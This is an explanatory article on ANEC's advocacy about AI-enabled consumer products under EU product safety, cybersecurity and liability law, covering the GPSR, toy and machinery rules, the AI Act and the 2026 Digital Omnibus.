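# ANEC on AI in consumer products: EU product safety and liability law

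## ANEC and how EU product safety law works

ANEC, the European Association for the Co-ordination of Consumer Representation in Standardisation, represents consumers in the committees that write Europe's technical standards. It dates from 1995 and is an international non-profit association under Belgian law, based in Brussels. Since at least 2020 it has also pressed for changes in how European Union (EU) law treats consumer goods that contain artificial intelligence (AI) or connect to the internet, such as toys, household appliances, cameras and domestic robots. These goods are subject to safety law, which determines what a company may sell, and liability law, which determines who pays when a product has hurt somebody.

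ANEC is open to national consumer organisations in 34 countries: the 27 EU members, Iceland, Norway, Switzerland, North Macedonia, Serbia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA) fund its core work, and the national organisations contribute in kind. ANEC lobbies the European Commission while receiving Commission money, which raises the question of its independence. In its list of frequently asked questions, ANEC responds by pointing to open disagreements with the Commission, for example over whether the standard for cigarette lighters should include a test with a panel of children.

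Consumers need a representative because business interests dominate the work of the three European standardisation organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which are private associations. CEN and CENELEC also rely on national delegations, and many countries have few or no consumer experts to send. ANEC pools the available experts and, according to its FAQ, is represented in about 175 European technical committees and working groups. That figure may be old, since the FAQ still cites a product safety directive that the EU repealed in 2024.

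According to its *List of comments 2026* (2026), ANEC gave unfavourable opinions on seven draft standards for electrical appliances, including tumble dryers and cooking ranges, between 6 and 9 February 2026. In the same weeks it commented on drafts about risk management, logging and human oversight of AI, and sent the Commission feedback on AI in gas appliances. ANEC can give opinions on draft standards, but only the national standards bodies can vote on them.

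ANEC often works with BEUC, the European Consumer Organisation. They are the only two of four consumer federations that receive a Commission subsidy, according to the European Commission's *European and international consumer organisations*. BEUC covers a much wider range of issues, from financial services and roaming charges to consumer redress, while ANEC keeps to standards and the product laws that rely on them. When ANEC (2021) commented on the Commission's proposal for an AI Act, it referred readers to BEUC on biometrics, the list of high-risk uses of AI, and specific consumer rights, including redress. It added in a footnote that such rights should cover all AI systems, not only high-risk ones.

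### A tumble dryer under the New Legislative Framework

Most EU product laws follow a model called the New Legislative Framework (NLF), which dates from 2008. Each law sets broad safety requirements and leaves the technical detail to standards. Suppose a company wants to sell a tumble dryer that its owner can start from a phone.

The company first has to work out which laws apply. Because the dryer contains a Wi-Fi radio, the main one is the Radio Equipment Directive, which covers electrical safety, electromagnetic interference, use of the radio spectrum and, for devices that can reach the internet, cybersecurity. Its general requirements oblige the company to protect users from electric shock and burns, but they do not specify how hot a surface may get or how to test a dryer with a fault.

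Standards supply that part. The Commission asks the standardisation organisations to write one, their committees draft it, and the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and a dryer that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company may prove safety some other way, but few have much reason to, since the presumption is valuable and an alternative proof costs money.

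So a committee of mostly industry experts can in practice decide how safe a dryer has to be. ANEC accepts the model but wants firmer limits on it. According to CEN-CENELEC's summary, *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*, which covers the EU's standardisation rules, ANEC holds that standards must follow political decisions and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for checking them against EU law. In its paper on revising the NLF, ANEC (2026) also calls on legislators to word the essential requirements clearly and objectively, so that a standard supplies a technical method and not a legal interpretation.

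The dryer must then undergo conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the requirements. For most consumer products the manufacturer can do this alone. Under the Radio Equipment Directive, the manufacturer may always assess electrical safety itself, but it may assess the radio spectrum and cybersecurity requirements itself only if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise it must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the purpose. ANEC doubts that these bodies are uniformly good, because member states assess their competence differently and accreditation is optional. It wants accreditation made compulsory.

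The company then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the dryer. If the manufacturer alone assessed the dryer, ANEC considers the marking no more than the manufacturer's claim to have complied, but many shoppers take it for a seal of quality or a sign that somebody has tested the product. In 2021 ANEC wanted the marking moved from products to the technical file. By January 2026 it was proposing a digital-only marking, with an information campaign to explain the change.

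Market surveillance begins once the dryer is in the shops. National authorities check products on sale and can order a withdrawal, which stops goods in the supply chain from reaching buyers, or a recall, which brings back goods that consumers already own. If the maker assessed the product alone, this check may be the first by anyone outside the company.

### Which law covers what

Different products fall under different laws. The broadest is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), which requires businesses to sell only safe products. Its safety requirements apply to risks that no more specific law, such as the Radio Equipment Directive, already covers. This includes the risks of products that have no specific law of their own, such as many childcare articles.

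Toys have their own law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), or Toy Safety Regulation. Machinery has one too, which matters to consumers mostly for products such as power tools and robotic lawnmowers. The AI Act applies across all these product categories because it regulates AI systems by the risk they pose. Its main duties fall on "high-risk" systems, including certain AI built into regulated products. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed several of the AI Act's dates. It also made the Machinery Regulation the primary framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by EUROGIP (2026), a French organisation concerned with occupational risks.

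| Law | Purpose | Date of application |
|---|---|---|
| GPSR, Regulation (EU) 2023/988 | Requires all consumer products to be safe; covers risks that specific laws leave out | 13 December 2024 |
| Toy Safety Regulation, (EU) 2025/2509 | Safety of products for play by children under 14 | 1 August 2030; some provisions, including those on notified bodies, from 1 January 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230 | Safety of machinery, including AI that performs a safety function in it | 20 January 2027, under the text as corrected in 2023 |
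| Radio Equipment Directive, 2014/53/EU | Safety, interference, spectrum use and, for some devices, cybersecurity and privacy | 13 June 2016; cybersecurity and privacy requirements from 1 August 2025 |
| AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 | Protects health, safety and fundamental rights from the risks of AI systems | 2 August 2026 in general; high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
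| Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853 | Compensation for people whom a defective product harms | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026; Directive 85/374/EEC governs earlier ones |

The laws' start dates don't line up. In December 2026, for example, the 2009 Toy Safety Directive still governs a talking doll with AI inside. The AI Act's main duties apply from August 2028 if the doll's AI counts as high-risk, and the new toy rules apply two years after that. Even then, shops may keep selling dolls that were lawfully on the market before the new rules applied.

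Part of the delay comes from the NLF's design, because a law that leaves the detail to standards is hard to apply before those standards exist. Article 113 of the AI Act (2024), *Entry into force and application*, originally set 2 August 2027 as the date when the rules for high-risk AI in products would start to apply. The Digital Omnibus postponed that date by a year. In its recitals, the legislators wrote that late standards, and late arrangements for governance and conformity assessment in the member states, had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

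Five of the six laws in the table are safety laws. They let authorities act before harm occurs, for example by ordering a recall because a dryer might catch fire. The Product Liability Directive applies after harm has occurred, and the injured person has to bring the claim. Under Article 43 of the GPSR, an order to withdraw or recall a product does not affect the assessment of anyone's liability. A company that recalls a dryer must normally offer the owner a choice of at least two remedies from repair, replacement and refund. These remedies cover only the dryer, so if it has already burned down the kitchen, the owner still has the right to claim damages.

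### Why AI products fit badly

ANEC's central argument is that this system developed around goods that pose mechanical, electrical and chemical risks and change little after sale, whereas AI products bring other kinds of risk and can change after they are sold.

For each product law, legislators chose conformity assessment procedures from a standard set, called modules, with the sector's familiar hazards in mind. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act relied on those existing choices. ANEC objected that most AI toys and connected appliances would therefore undergo only self-assessment by the manufacturer, even where the AI posed a high risk. It wanted a new risk assessment for all AI products, based on the nature and likelihood of the hazard, to determine how strict the procedure should be.

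Later legislation supports ANEC's view that product law is narrow. The particular safety requirements in the Toy Safety Regulation, adopted four years after ANEC's paper, cover physical and mechanical properties, flammability, chemicals, electricity, hygiene and radioactivity. The legislators deliberately set no particular requirements for hazards that come from AI, reasoning that the AI Act deals with them. A general safety requirement still covers hazards that the particular ones miss, but a child's protection from the AI in a doll depends heavily on whether the AI Act's main duties apply to that doll.

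Self-learning products can also change after sale. A laboratory's test of an ordinary thermostat will still hold a year later, apart from wear, but if a dryer's software keeps adjusting when to cut the heat, the dryer may come to behave in ways that nobody tested. ANEC pointed out that labels and instructions have the same problem, because they describe the product as it was on the day of sale and are of little help once its behaviour has changed. ANEC and BEUC both propose continued conformity, the principle that a product must stay safe and secure for its whole expected life.

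I would not want to overstate how static the law was, ANEC's critics could fairly reply.

The general duty to sell safe products has long covered the time a product is in use. The 2001 directive that preceded the GPSR already included duration of use in its definition of a safe product, and the GPSR refers to the "actual duration of use". Its recitals add that a software update can change a product so substantially that it needs a new risk assessment. ANEC's complaint is stronger against the procedures than against the duty. Conformity assessment takes place before the sale, and where the manufacturer carries it out alone, no outsider has to examine the product afterwards unless an authority selects it for a check.

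ANEC also thought the Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI systems too narrowly, as software. It argued that the risk of many applications depends on the hardware. It gave the example of face recognition software, which can do little and poses limited risk when connected to a simple low-resolution camera, but poses a very significant risk when connected to a high-performance camera, a night-vision camera or a network of many cameras.

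ANEC therefore proposed to define an AI system as "a combination of AI with hardware or other devices" that generates outputs for objectives set by humans. The Commission's examples of outputs included predictions and recommendations. ANEC added movements and actions, which a domestic robot produces but a chatbot does not.

The example is a good one, but the wording, read literally, would leave out AI that is only software, such as the chatbots ANEC acknowledged in the same passage. ANEC wrote of adding a definition, so it may have meant the new one to stand beside the Commission's, though it did not explain how the two would work together. The AI Act as adopted in 2024 uses neither definition. It defines an AI system as a "machine-based system" that may adapt after deployment, which covers both chatbots and robots but does not make hardware part of the test.

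The GPSR comes closer to ANEC's point. Its Article 6 requires anyone assessing a product's safety to consider the other products that people will foreseeably use with it, including separate items that change how it works. A camera and an app bought separately can therefore be considered together. However, the GPSR protects health and safety, and the main danger of face recognition on a powerful camera is to privacy.

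## Keeping a product safe after sale: updates, learning and security

Before the GPSR, the General Product Safety Directive of 2001 required consumer goods to be safe. While the Commission was preparing to replace it, BEUC and ANEC (2020) argued that four of its basic concepts were outdated: safety, product, maintenance and placing on the market. Each left a gap in the rules for products that connect to the internet or learn from data.

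### Four outdated concepts and one remedy

The Directive defined a safe product broadly, but in BEUC and ANEC's view the definition had traditionally been taken to cover only risks to health and physical safety, such as mechanical and chemical ones. They asked what would happen if a hacker used a security flaw in a connected oven to start a fire, or if a self-driving car lost its connection and crashed. They also questioned the rule that a safe product may carry the minimum risk compatible with its use, since nobody knew what that minimum would be for a connected product.

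The definition of a product did not mention software, whether built in or downloaded later, so it was unclear who would be responsible for a danger caused by an update or by a product that had changed through learning. The two organisations cited a press report about a bug in Nest thermostats that had turned off some owners' heating.

Under the Directive, maintenance requirements counted towards a product's safety, but it was unclear whether maintenance included software updates. The law also had no clear answer for cases where a producer stopped issuing updates or owners failed to install them. A product had to be safe when it was placed on the market, meaning when it first went on sale. The Directive did not specify how far the producer had to monitor it after the owner, the manufacturer or a service company had installed new software.

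Under the proposed remedy, continued conformity, producers would have to continuously repeat their risk assessment against appropriate standards to keep a product safe and secure after sale. A product that makes decisions by algorithm would also need a fallback plan in case something went wrong. BEUC and ANEC objected that manufacturers alone decide when to send updates, and suggested that safety law could restrict changes that make a product less safe or remove functions the consumer paid for.

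Sales law offered a precedent, since it already made sellers responsible for providing updates for as long as a consumer may reasonably expect them. But under sales law the buyer has to make a claim, whereas safety law lets an authority act for everyone who owns the product. The paper left open who would decide a product's expected lifespan, which a manufacturer would need to know before it could plan for the cost of updates.

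The European Commission had accepted part of this diagnosis six months earlier. Its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) compared an update to maintenance, provided that the update did not significantly modify the product or introduce risks that the first assessment had not foreseen. A substantially changed product might count as new and need a fresh check. The Commission also pointed out that updates can protect people. During a recall in 2017, a phone maker used an update to cut the battery capacity of the dangerous phones to zero, so that their owners would stop using them.

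### The smartwatch recall

One of the failures that BEUC and ANEC described had already happened with the Safe-KID-One, a children's smartwatch sold under the Enox brand. The watch had GPS, a microphone and a speaker, and parents used an app to locate and call the child. Iceland reported it through Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous non-food products. *EU Recalls Children's Smartwatch Over Security Concerns*, a note by the law firm Hunton, dates the alert to 1 February 2019.

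A 2019 alert in the European Commission's *Safety Gate* reported that the app for a children's smartwatch exchanged data with its server without encryption, and that the server gave access to people who had not logged in. An attacker could read and change location histories and phone numbers, make a watch call any number, talk to the child or find the child by GPS. The alert classed the risk as serious and recorded a recall from end users as Iceland's measure. The BBC's *Children's smartwatch recalled over data fears* attributes the recall order to the Commission, which runs the alert system.

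Enox called the decision "excessive", and its founder told the BBC that the Icelandic distributor had appealed. He also said that the watch had passed German regulators' tests the year before and that the version in question was no longer on sale. Having stopped sales is a weak defence against a recall, because a recall concerns the watches that families already own.

In its 2020 report, the European Commission used this watch as an example of how a security hole might also be a safety defect. The Commission conceded that the watch would not directly harm the child wearing it. But parents buy such a watch to keep a child safe, so they would expect it not to let strangers track or contact the child. I find this argument convincing for the watch, but it would not help much with a hacked light bulb, because people don't buy light bulbs for protection.

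The Commission also interpreted product safety broadly, as already covering cyber risks and the loss of a connection, such as when a fire alarm goes offline and fails to warn anyone. It still thought explicit provisions could give users better protection and more legal certainty.

The legal basis for the recall was less clear. The alert recorded a breach of the Radio Equipment Directive but cited no article. The Directive's specific requirements on privacy and fraud did not yet apply to any product, so they cannot have been the basis. The most likely basis is the Directive's general duty to protect users' health and safety, and an authority relying on that duty has to treat a data leak as a danger to users' health or safety.

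### Cybersecurity rules for radio equipment

In its reply to a Commission consultation, ANEC (2019) argued that authorities needed a firmer legal basis for taking connected products with security flaws off the market. It described tests from two Norwegian Consumer Council campaigns. In the 2016 tests, a stranger could use a phone to speak to a child through a connected toy, over Bluetooth, from up to 20 metres away. In 2017, two of the four children's watches tested had flaws that could let an attacker take control of the app, follow the child's location and contact the child.

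Article 3(3) of the Directive already contained suitable requirements, but they applied only to the kinds of equipment the Commission selected in a delegated act, a measure that fills in the details of a law. ANEC supported an act on privacy and fraud and asked the Commission to consider network protection too. Delegated Regulation 2022/30 covers all three and has applied since 1 August 2025. The table combines the summary of requirements in BSI's *Radio Equipment Directive cybersecurity testing for radio products* with the scope of the matching standards from *Digital Society*, ANEC's page on its work in this field.

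| Requirement | Standard | Equipment the standard covers |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(3)(d): do not harm the network or misuse its resources | EN 18031-1 | Internet-connected radio equipment |
| Article 3(3)(e): protect personal data and privacy | EN 18031-2 | Equipment that processes data: internet-connected devices, childcare devices, toys and wearables |
| Article 3(3)(f): support protection from fraud | EN 18031-3 | Internet-connected equipment that processes virtual money or monetary value |

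If a company put a watch like the Safe-KID-One on the market today, an authority could act because the watch fails to protect personal data, without having to show that a child was in physical danger.

The scope depends heavily on what "internet-connected" means. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a digital technology trade association, welcomed the draft definition but objected that the word "can" still appeared to capture misuse of equipment. In guidance on the final rules, Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2026) looks at whether the equipment runs an open or proprietary protocol that allows internet communication.

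ANEC helped write the EN 18031 standards but declined to support them. It considered the requirements in the 2023 drafts very high-level and the testing method unclear. It also objected that "unless" conditions gave manufacturers too much freedom and that the tests did not assess manufacturers' justifications. The drafts failed at that stage, but revised versions passed the formal vote in 2024, again without ANEC's support. The consultant who assesses harmonised standards gave the revised versions a negative assessment, partly because they lacked a risk assessment.

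The Commission nevertheless cited the standards in the Official Journal in January 2025, with restrictions. For example, a device whose owner may choose not to set a password gets no presumption of conformity on that point. The same applies to a toy or childcare device whose access controls do not ensure parental control. If the restrictions prevent a manufacturer from relying fully on the harmonised standards, it must involve a notified body. ANEC believes the Commission acknowledged many of its concerns through the restrictions, but still wants further work on the standards.

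The Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the cybersecurity of products with digital elements, will soon replace the delegated regulation. According to the Product Compliance Institute's *EU* (2025), a notice about the repeal, the Act's requirements include everything in the three points above and apply in full from 11 December 2027. The radio rules only set conditions for putting a device on the market, but the Act also requires manufacturers to deal with vulnerabilities during a support period, normally of at least five years, which comes close to the security half of continued conformity.

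### The 2021 demands and the final GPSR

The radio rules do not cover apps and chatbots, and their three cybersecurity requirements do not address products that learn. The GPSR is the fallback for these gaps. In *Keeping consumers safe from dangerous products* (2021), BEUC and ANEC welcomed most of the Commission's draft and asked for changes to several articles.

ANEC wanted legislators to keep the new safety criteria in the draft General Product Safety Regulation, and they did. Under Article 6 of the final text, a safety assessment must consider the cybersecurity features a product needs against outside interference that could affect its safety, including a lost connection, and the product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities". Both criteria apply only where the nature of the product requires them.

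DIGITALEUROPE (2022) had asked for both to be deleted. It argued that no agreed standards defined "appropriate" cybersecurity, that importers and distributors could not check it, and that the radio rules and the AI Act would overlap with the provisions. The final law largely avoids the overlap, since the GPSR's safety requirements do not apply to risks covered by a specific EU law. The complaint about vagueness is stronger, because a manufacturer must take learning into account but Article 6 does not specify how much unpredictability is acceptable.

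The draft also applied the criteria only to products that had no presumption of safety. BEUC and ANEC wanted this condition deleted, so that the criteria would bind companies, standards writers and authorities from a product's design to its disposal. The legislators moved the condition to Article 8, which lists further aids to assessment such as international standards and codes of good practice. The criteria in Article 6 now apply without it.

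The presumption still reduces the work, because under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025), a full assessment is necessary only where a product lacks the presumption or the standards leave a risk uncovered. A standard that does not cover learning gives no presumption about it, so a manufacturer that follows an old standard of this kind must still consider learning. BEUC and ANEC had also asked for an explicit link between the criteria and the drafting of standards. Article 7 requires the Commission to set specific safety requirements for standards to cover, but does not mention the criteria.

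The draft definition of a safe product referred to misuse and to the "actual duration of use". BEUC and ANEC welcomed the mention of duration as a reference to continued conformity. DIGITALEUROPE wanted both removed, arguing that a manufacturer cannot control how long people keep using a product. The final definition drops misuse, as DIGITALEUROPE wanted, but keeps duration. It can still cover misuse, because "reasonably foreseeable conditions of use" can include using a product in the wrong way. It sets no number of years, so the industry's worry about an open-ended duty remains.

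BEUC and ANEC wanted Article 6 to list mental health risks from connected products. The legislators put them only in the recitals, the preamble that helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own. DIGITALEUROPE had opposed any mention, arguing that depression may come from social behaviour or from content that people view through a product, rather than from the product itself. The European Commission now reads the definition of safety as including mental health. Under its guidelines, a product's design and foreseen use should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. This focus on what the manufacturer controls partly answers DIGITALEUROPE's objection, but proving that a design caused someone's anxiety will often be difficult.

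The same guidelines treat apps and chatbots as products, and give the example of an update that overworks a processor until the device overheats. This answers the old question of whether software is a product as far as guidelines can, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the law, and the GPSR's definition refers to "any item" without naming software.

The GPSR's rule on substantial modification matters for updates, although the 2021 paper made no specific demand on it. Under Article 13, a physical or digital change is substantial if it affects safety, was not foreseen in the initial risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the existing one or raises the risk. Changes that consumers make for their own use do not count. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product takes on the manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the whole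 product if the change affects the whole.

Article 13 has limited reach because it applies to companies other than the original manufacturer, and most updates come from the manufacturer. The expectation that the manufacturer will reassess the risk after a substantial update appears in a recital, although the articles do require it to keep its technical documentation current and to act if it has reason to believe the product is dangerous. Neither these duties nor Article 13 apply to products under harmonised product laws, so the rules on updates to a Wi-Fi dryer or a smartwatch have to come from the Radio Equipment Directive or another specific law.

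BEUC and ANEC were also concerned about the GPSR's role as a safety net. They argued that a specific law may be intended to ensure safety and still miss a particular risk or address it too weakly. They proposed wording that would let the GPSR fill gaps while a specific law was being revised, and apply to risks that such a law did not "specifically" regulate. The legislators adopted neither phrase and kept the test of whether the specific law covers the risk. The Commission's guidelines apply that test generously to AI, allowing the GPSR to cover self-learning in low-voltage appliances if the Low Voltage Directive does not, as well as the safety risks of low-risk AI products. On a plain reading, though, an authority cannot use the GPSR to demand more where a specific law covers a risk inadequately.

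### Products that learn

In its 2021 comments on the proposed AI Act, ANEC objected to judging an AI system by its intended use. Manufacturers define that use, and people often use products in other ways. ANEC instead proposed "foreseeable use", which would depend on the system's technical characteristics, how people behave, the other products around it, and how the seller presents it. A product should not cause harm in any reasonably foreseeable use, even one the manufacturer did not intend. ANEC added that intended use does not account for the potential effects of machine learning.

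The adopted AI Act does part of what ANEC wanted: it requires providers of high-risk systems to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose. ANEC also wanted a change in foreseeable use to count as a substantial modification, but the Act's definition still refers to the intended purpose.

ANEC's sharpest doubt concerned Article 43(4), which requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk AI system. The article exempts changes that result from the system learning after sale, as long as the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. If a dryer's AI counted as high-risk, for instance, the provider might document that learning could vary the drying time within fixed limits, and changes within those limits would not require a new assessment.

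ANEC doubted that closed, pre-determined systems with total control over the data they use exist. This objection is strong for a system whose behaviour depends on whatever data it receives in people's homes, but weaker for the dryer, because a manufacturer can cap the temperature and drying time without controlling the data. Much depends on whether assessors accept only such limits or also accept a general statement that the system will improve with use. The Commission made a similar distinction in its 2020 report, saying that the existing rules could handle behaviour a manufacturer can determine in advance, but that a new assessment might be necessary where learning changes the intended use and affects compliance.

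Fixed labels and instructions also fail to keep up with a product that learns. ANEC gave the Ecolabel as an example of information about a static product. In its 2026 paper on the NLF, ANEC supported digital compliance information that stays available for a product's expected lifetime and shows recalls at once. It also insisted that warnings and instructions critical to safe use always come on paper, because not everyone has digital access or skills. Both demands are reasonable, but a paper copy cannot be updated when the product changes.

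The same paper contains ANEC's most concrete proposal for changes after sale. Manufacturers would have to document later product changes clearly and inform notified bodies, which could then update the certificate or check the product again. Part of this duty already exists. When a notified body has certified a product type, the manufacturer must tell that body about changes to the type that may affect its conformity. ANEC did not explain how far its proposal would cover updates to products already in people's homes. For most consumer goods, the manufacturer alone assesses the product, so there is no notified body to inform.

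## Who checks an AI product before sale: toys, machinery and the AI Act

For AI inside a consumer product, the AI Act's main duties apply only if the AI passes a test in Article 6(1). It must meet two conditions:

- The AI is a safety component of a product that falls under one of the laws in the Act's Annex I, or is itself such a product.
- That product law requires third-party conformity assessment.

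The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, currently defines a safety component as any part meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them.

Suppose the AI in a Wi-Fi tumble dryer cuts the heat before the laundry can catch fire. This makes it a safety component, but it is high-risk only if the dryer also needs an outside assessment. The manufacturer may always assess electrical safety itself. The dryer may need a notified body to assess its use of radio spectrum, which might have been enough to make the AI high-risk before the Digital Omnibus. Now an outside assessment doesn't count if it is required solely for risks other than those to health and safety. On a plain reading, the dryer's AI is therefore not high-risk, even though its failure could start a fire.

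This supports ANEC's 2021 objection to the Act's reliance on existing assessment procedures. ANEC argued that any AI system can cause harm, so classifying only a limited group of systems as high-risk would miss dangerous ones.

ANEC also asked for the Low Voltage Directive to be added to the list of product laws, because many AI products would be domestic robots. This would have achieved little, since that Directive also relies on the manufacturer's own assessment. ANEC's broader proposal, a risk assessment for every AI product, could have caught the dryer. But ANEC did not specify who would carry out the assessment. If the manufacturer did, it would decide how strictly to examine its own product.

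In *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023), business groups complained that the test went beyond safety components and safety-related software by also covering AI that is itself the product.

### What BEUC and ANEC wanted from toy law

BEUC and ANEC set out their joint position on the new toy law in December 2023. They wrote to the member states' representatives in January 2025, while Parliament and Council were negotiating the final text. The table compares the AI-related requests in BEUC and ANEC's *The consumer perspective on the draft Toy Safety Regulation* (2025) with the outcome in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509* (2025).

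| Request | Final Toy Safety Regulation |
|---|---|
| Put the precautionary principle in the main text | Article 1 includes it |
| Keep mental health in the general safety requirement | Article 5 refers only to "health"; recital 16 mentions mental health |
| Keep children's cognitive development there too | Neither Article 5 nor recital 16 mentions it |
| Keep the transition as short as possible | The main rules apply from 1 August 2030, about 55 months after the Regulation entered into force |

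The precautionary principle lets authorities act on reasonable grounds for concern while the science is inconclusive. This could matter for talking toys, whose effects on children may take years to study.

The Council succeeded in having a reference to children's psychological and mental health, well-being and cognitive development deleted from the draft of Article 5. The final law does require manufacturers of AI toys to consider children's particular vulnerabilities in their safety assessment, but only for the toy's intended use. Children often use toys in other ways, which is why the general safety requirement also covers foreseeable use.

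BEUC and ANEC called the Council's proposed 60-month delay unacceptable. They cited a 2013 study for the Commission that put the life cycle of a toy at between six months and two years, so manufacturers would be replacing most designs anyway. The Council also wanted to let shops sell old stock for a further 54 months. The final delay is only slightly shorter, and the Toy Safety Regulation sets no end date for selling old stock. If toys have such short life cycles, however, little of that stock will remain for long.

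### A doll with a chatbot

Suppose a manufacturer launches a doll with a chatbot in autumn 2030, when both the Toy Safety Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

Under toy law, the manufacturer must analyse the doll's hazards and make sure it poses no risk to health or safety in intended or foreseeable use. This clearly covers physical risks, such as a chatbot telling a child to climb onto a windowsill. It is less clear whether it covers psychological harm, such as a child becoming anxious or dependent on the doll. The hazards that every safety assessment must cover include chemicals, flammability and radioactivity but not psychological harm, although recital 16 supports including it.

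Whether a notified body must examine the doll depends largely on standards. Under Article 26 of the Toy Safety Regulation, the manufacturer assesses the doll without a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all the relevant safety requirements identified in its safety assessment. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt when standards are missing, have the same effect. If the manufacturer has listed harmful conversation as a hazard and no standard or specification covers it, a notified body must examine the doll.

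Recital 69, however, implies that ordinary toy standards would be enough, because it mentions only standards for the particular safety requirements, none of which concern AI. The article should prevail over the recital, but it creates a poor incentive, because a company that overlooks the risk of harmful conversation may avoid the outside check.

It is also unclear whether the AI Act would treat the chatbot as a safety component. Its purpose is to entertain, so it could qualify only if its failure would endanger health or safety. Telling a child to put a fork in a socket might count as such a failure, but fostering emotional dependence might not, because a chatbot that keeps a child talking may be working as designed. An AI filter that blocks dangerous suggestions is more likely to qualify because its purpose is to reduce risk, so adding this safeguard could bring the doll under stricter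 rules.

The condition about third-party assessment is also uncertain. According to recital 15 of the toy law, a manufacturer's option to avoid a notified body by applying harmonised standards should not affect whether the AI is high-risk. On that reading, almost any toy could meet the condition. But Article 26 obliges a manufacturer that has fully applied such standards to use self-assessment, which is hard to describe as a requirement for third-party assessment.

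The doll's cybersecurity is more likely to get an outside check. The Cyber Resilience Act requires one for internet-connected toys that speak, film or track location, unless the manufacturer has applied the relevant standards, specifications or certification schemes. A notified body might therefore test whether a stranger can hack the doll without anyone independent examining what it tells the child.

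### Machinery that keeps learning

Machinery law deals with AI more directly. When the Commission was considering revising the 2006 Machinery Directive, ANEC (2019) replied that the Directive had generally worked well but needed to cover AI, robots and other self-learning systems. It stressed the question of how to verify that such machines are safe and stay safe. ANEC wanted a regulation aligned with the NLF but did not say in its reply whether a notified body should do the verifying.

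The European Union's Machinery Regulation was partly a response to machines that learn, adapt and work in unstructured places such as building sites. It makes third-party certification mandatory for six categories of machinery, as EUbusiness reported. Two of these categories concern systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in. For a machine with a built-in system, the notified body has to assess only that system.

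For machinery on a second list, which includes portable chainsaws, manufacturers may do the assessment themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Manufacturers may assess all other machinery themselves.

DIGITALEUROPE (2021) urged legislators to keep self-assessment unless they had clear evidence for a change, and to limit outside checks to cases where existing practice had proved insufficient. This is reasonable for familiar machines with a long safety record, which a new kind of safety system lacks. Parliament's internal market committee favoured the stricter approach in May 2022, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs tighten control conditions on AI-driven machines*.

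Whether a product needs a notified body depends partly on what "self-evolving" means. A robotic lawnmower might use a camera and a trained model to stop its blades when it detects a child. If the model keeps learning in the garden, the system needs a notified body. If the manufacturer freezes the model before sale, the answer is less clear. A frozen model no longer evolves in the ordinary sense, but it acquired its behaviour through machine learning, and its mistakes may be just as hard to predict.

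The same question affects the mower's status under the AI Act. If the law does not require a notified body to assess the frozen model, the model does not meet the Article 6(1) test and is not high-risk, even though a child's safety depends on it.

### The 2026 dispute over the AI Act's reach

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two groups, Sections A and B. The Act's duties apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A, which included both toys and machinery. For products under Section B, legislators or the Commission have to write equivalent requirements into each product law.

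Industry had objected to direct application of the AI Act for years. The 2023 paper *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* argued that product law was already well suited to keeping AI-enabled products safe, and that the Act's requirements might duplicate or conflict with it. For example, a manufacturer might have to run two risk management procedures for one product.

By spring 2026, Parliament was proposing to remove Section A from the Act. On 8 April, ANEC, BEUC and 30 other organisations opposed this in an *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They warned that toys with AI safety components would lose their high-risk classification, although the new toy law relied on the AI Act to deal with AI risks. They added that legislators would have to amend about twelve laws to bring the requirements back, which would make the rules more complex. The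 signatories included doctors, hospitals and digital rights groups, but also TÜV Verband and TIC Council, which represent testing and certification companies with a commercial interest in outside checks.

ANEC, BEUC, the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe and the children's rights group 5Rights sent a second letter on 5 May, which appeared as BEUC's *Open Joint Letter on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They answered the duplication argument by saying that product laws generally did not address risks specific to AI, so there was nothing equivalent to streamline. They opposed even limited changes to Annex I or the classification rules, and objected that the proposals lacked a proper impact assessment.

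Their argument is strong for toys, because the toy law deliberately leaves AI hazards to the AI Act. It is weaker for machinery, where the new Regulation already covers some AI safety systems. The final Digital Omnibus, adopted on 8 July, reflects this difference. The legislators wrote in recital 37 that the AI Act complements product laws "without duplicating them", but accepted in recital 42 that the Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap. They moved machinery to Section B and left the other eleven laws, including the toy law, in Section A.

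The move need not lower protection for people who buy robotic lawnmowers. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. They must reflect the Act's rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and serious incident reporting, among others. If the Commission missed that date, the gap feared in the letters would open.

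The Commission must specify by August 2027 where, for the remaining Section A laws, it will limit the AI Act's duties because a product law already gives equivalent or better protection. If the four organisations are right that equivalent rules barely exist, this power should have little effect on toys.

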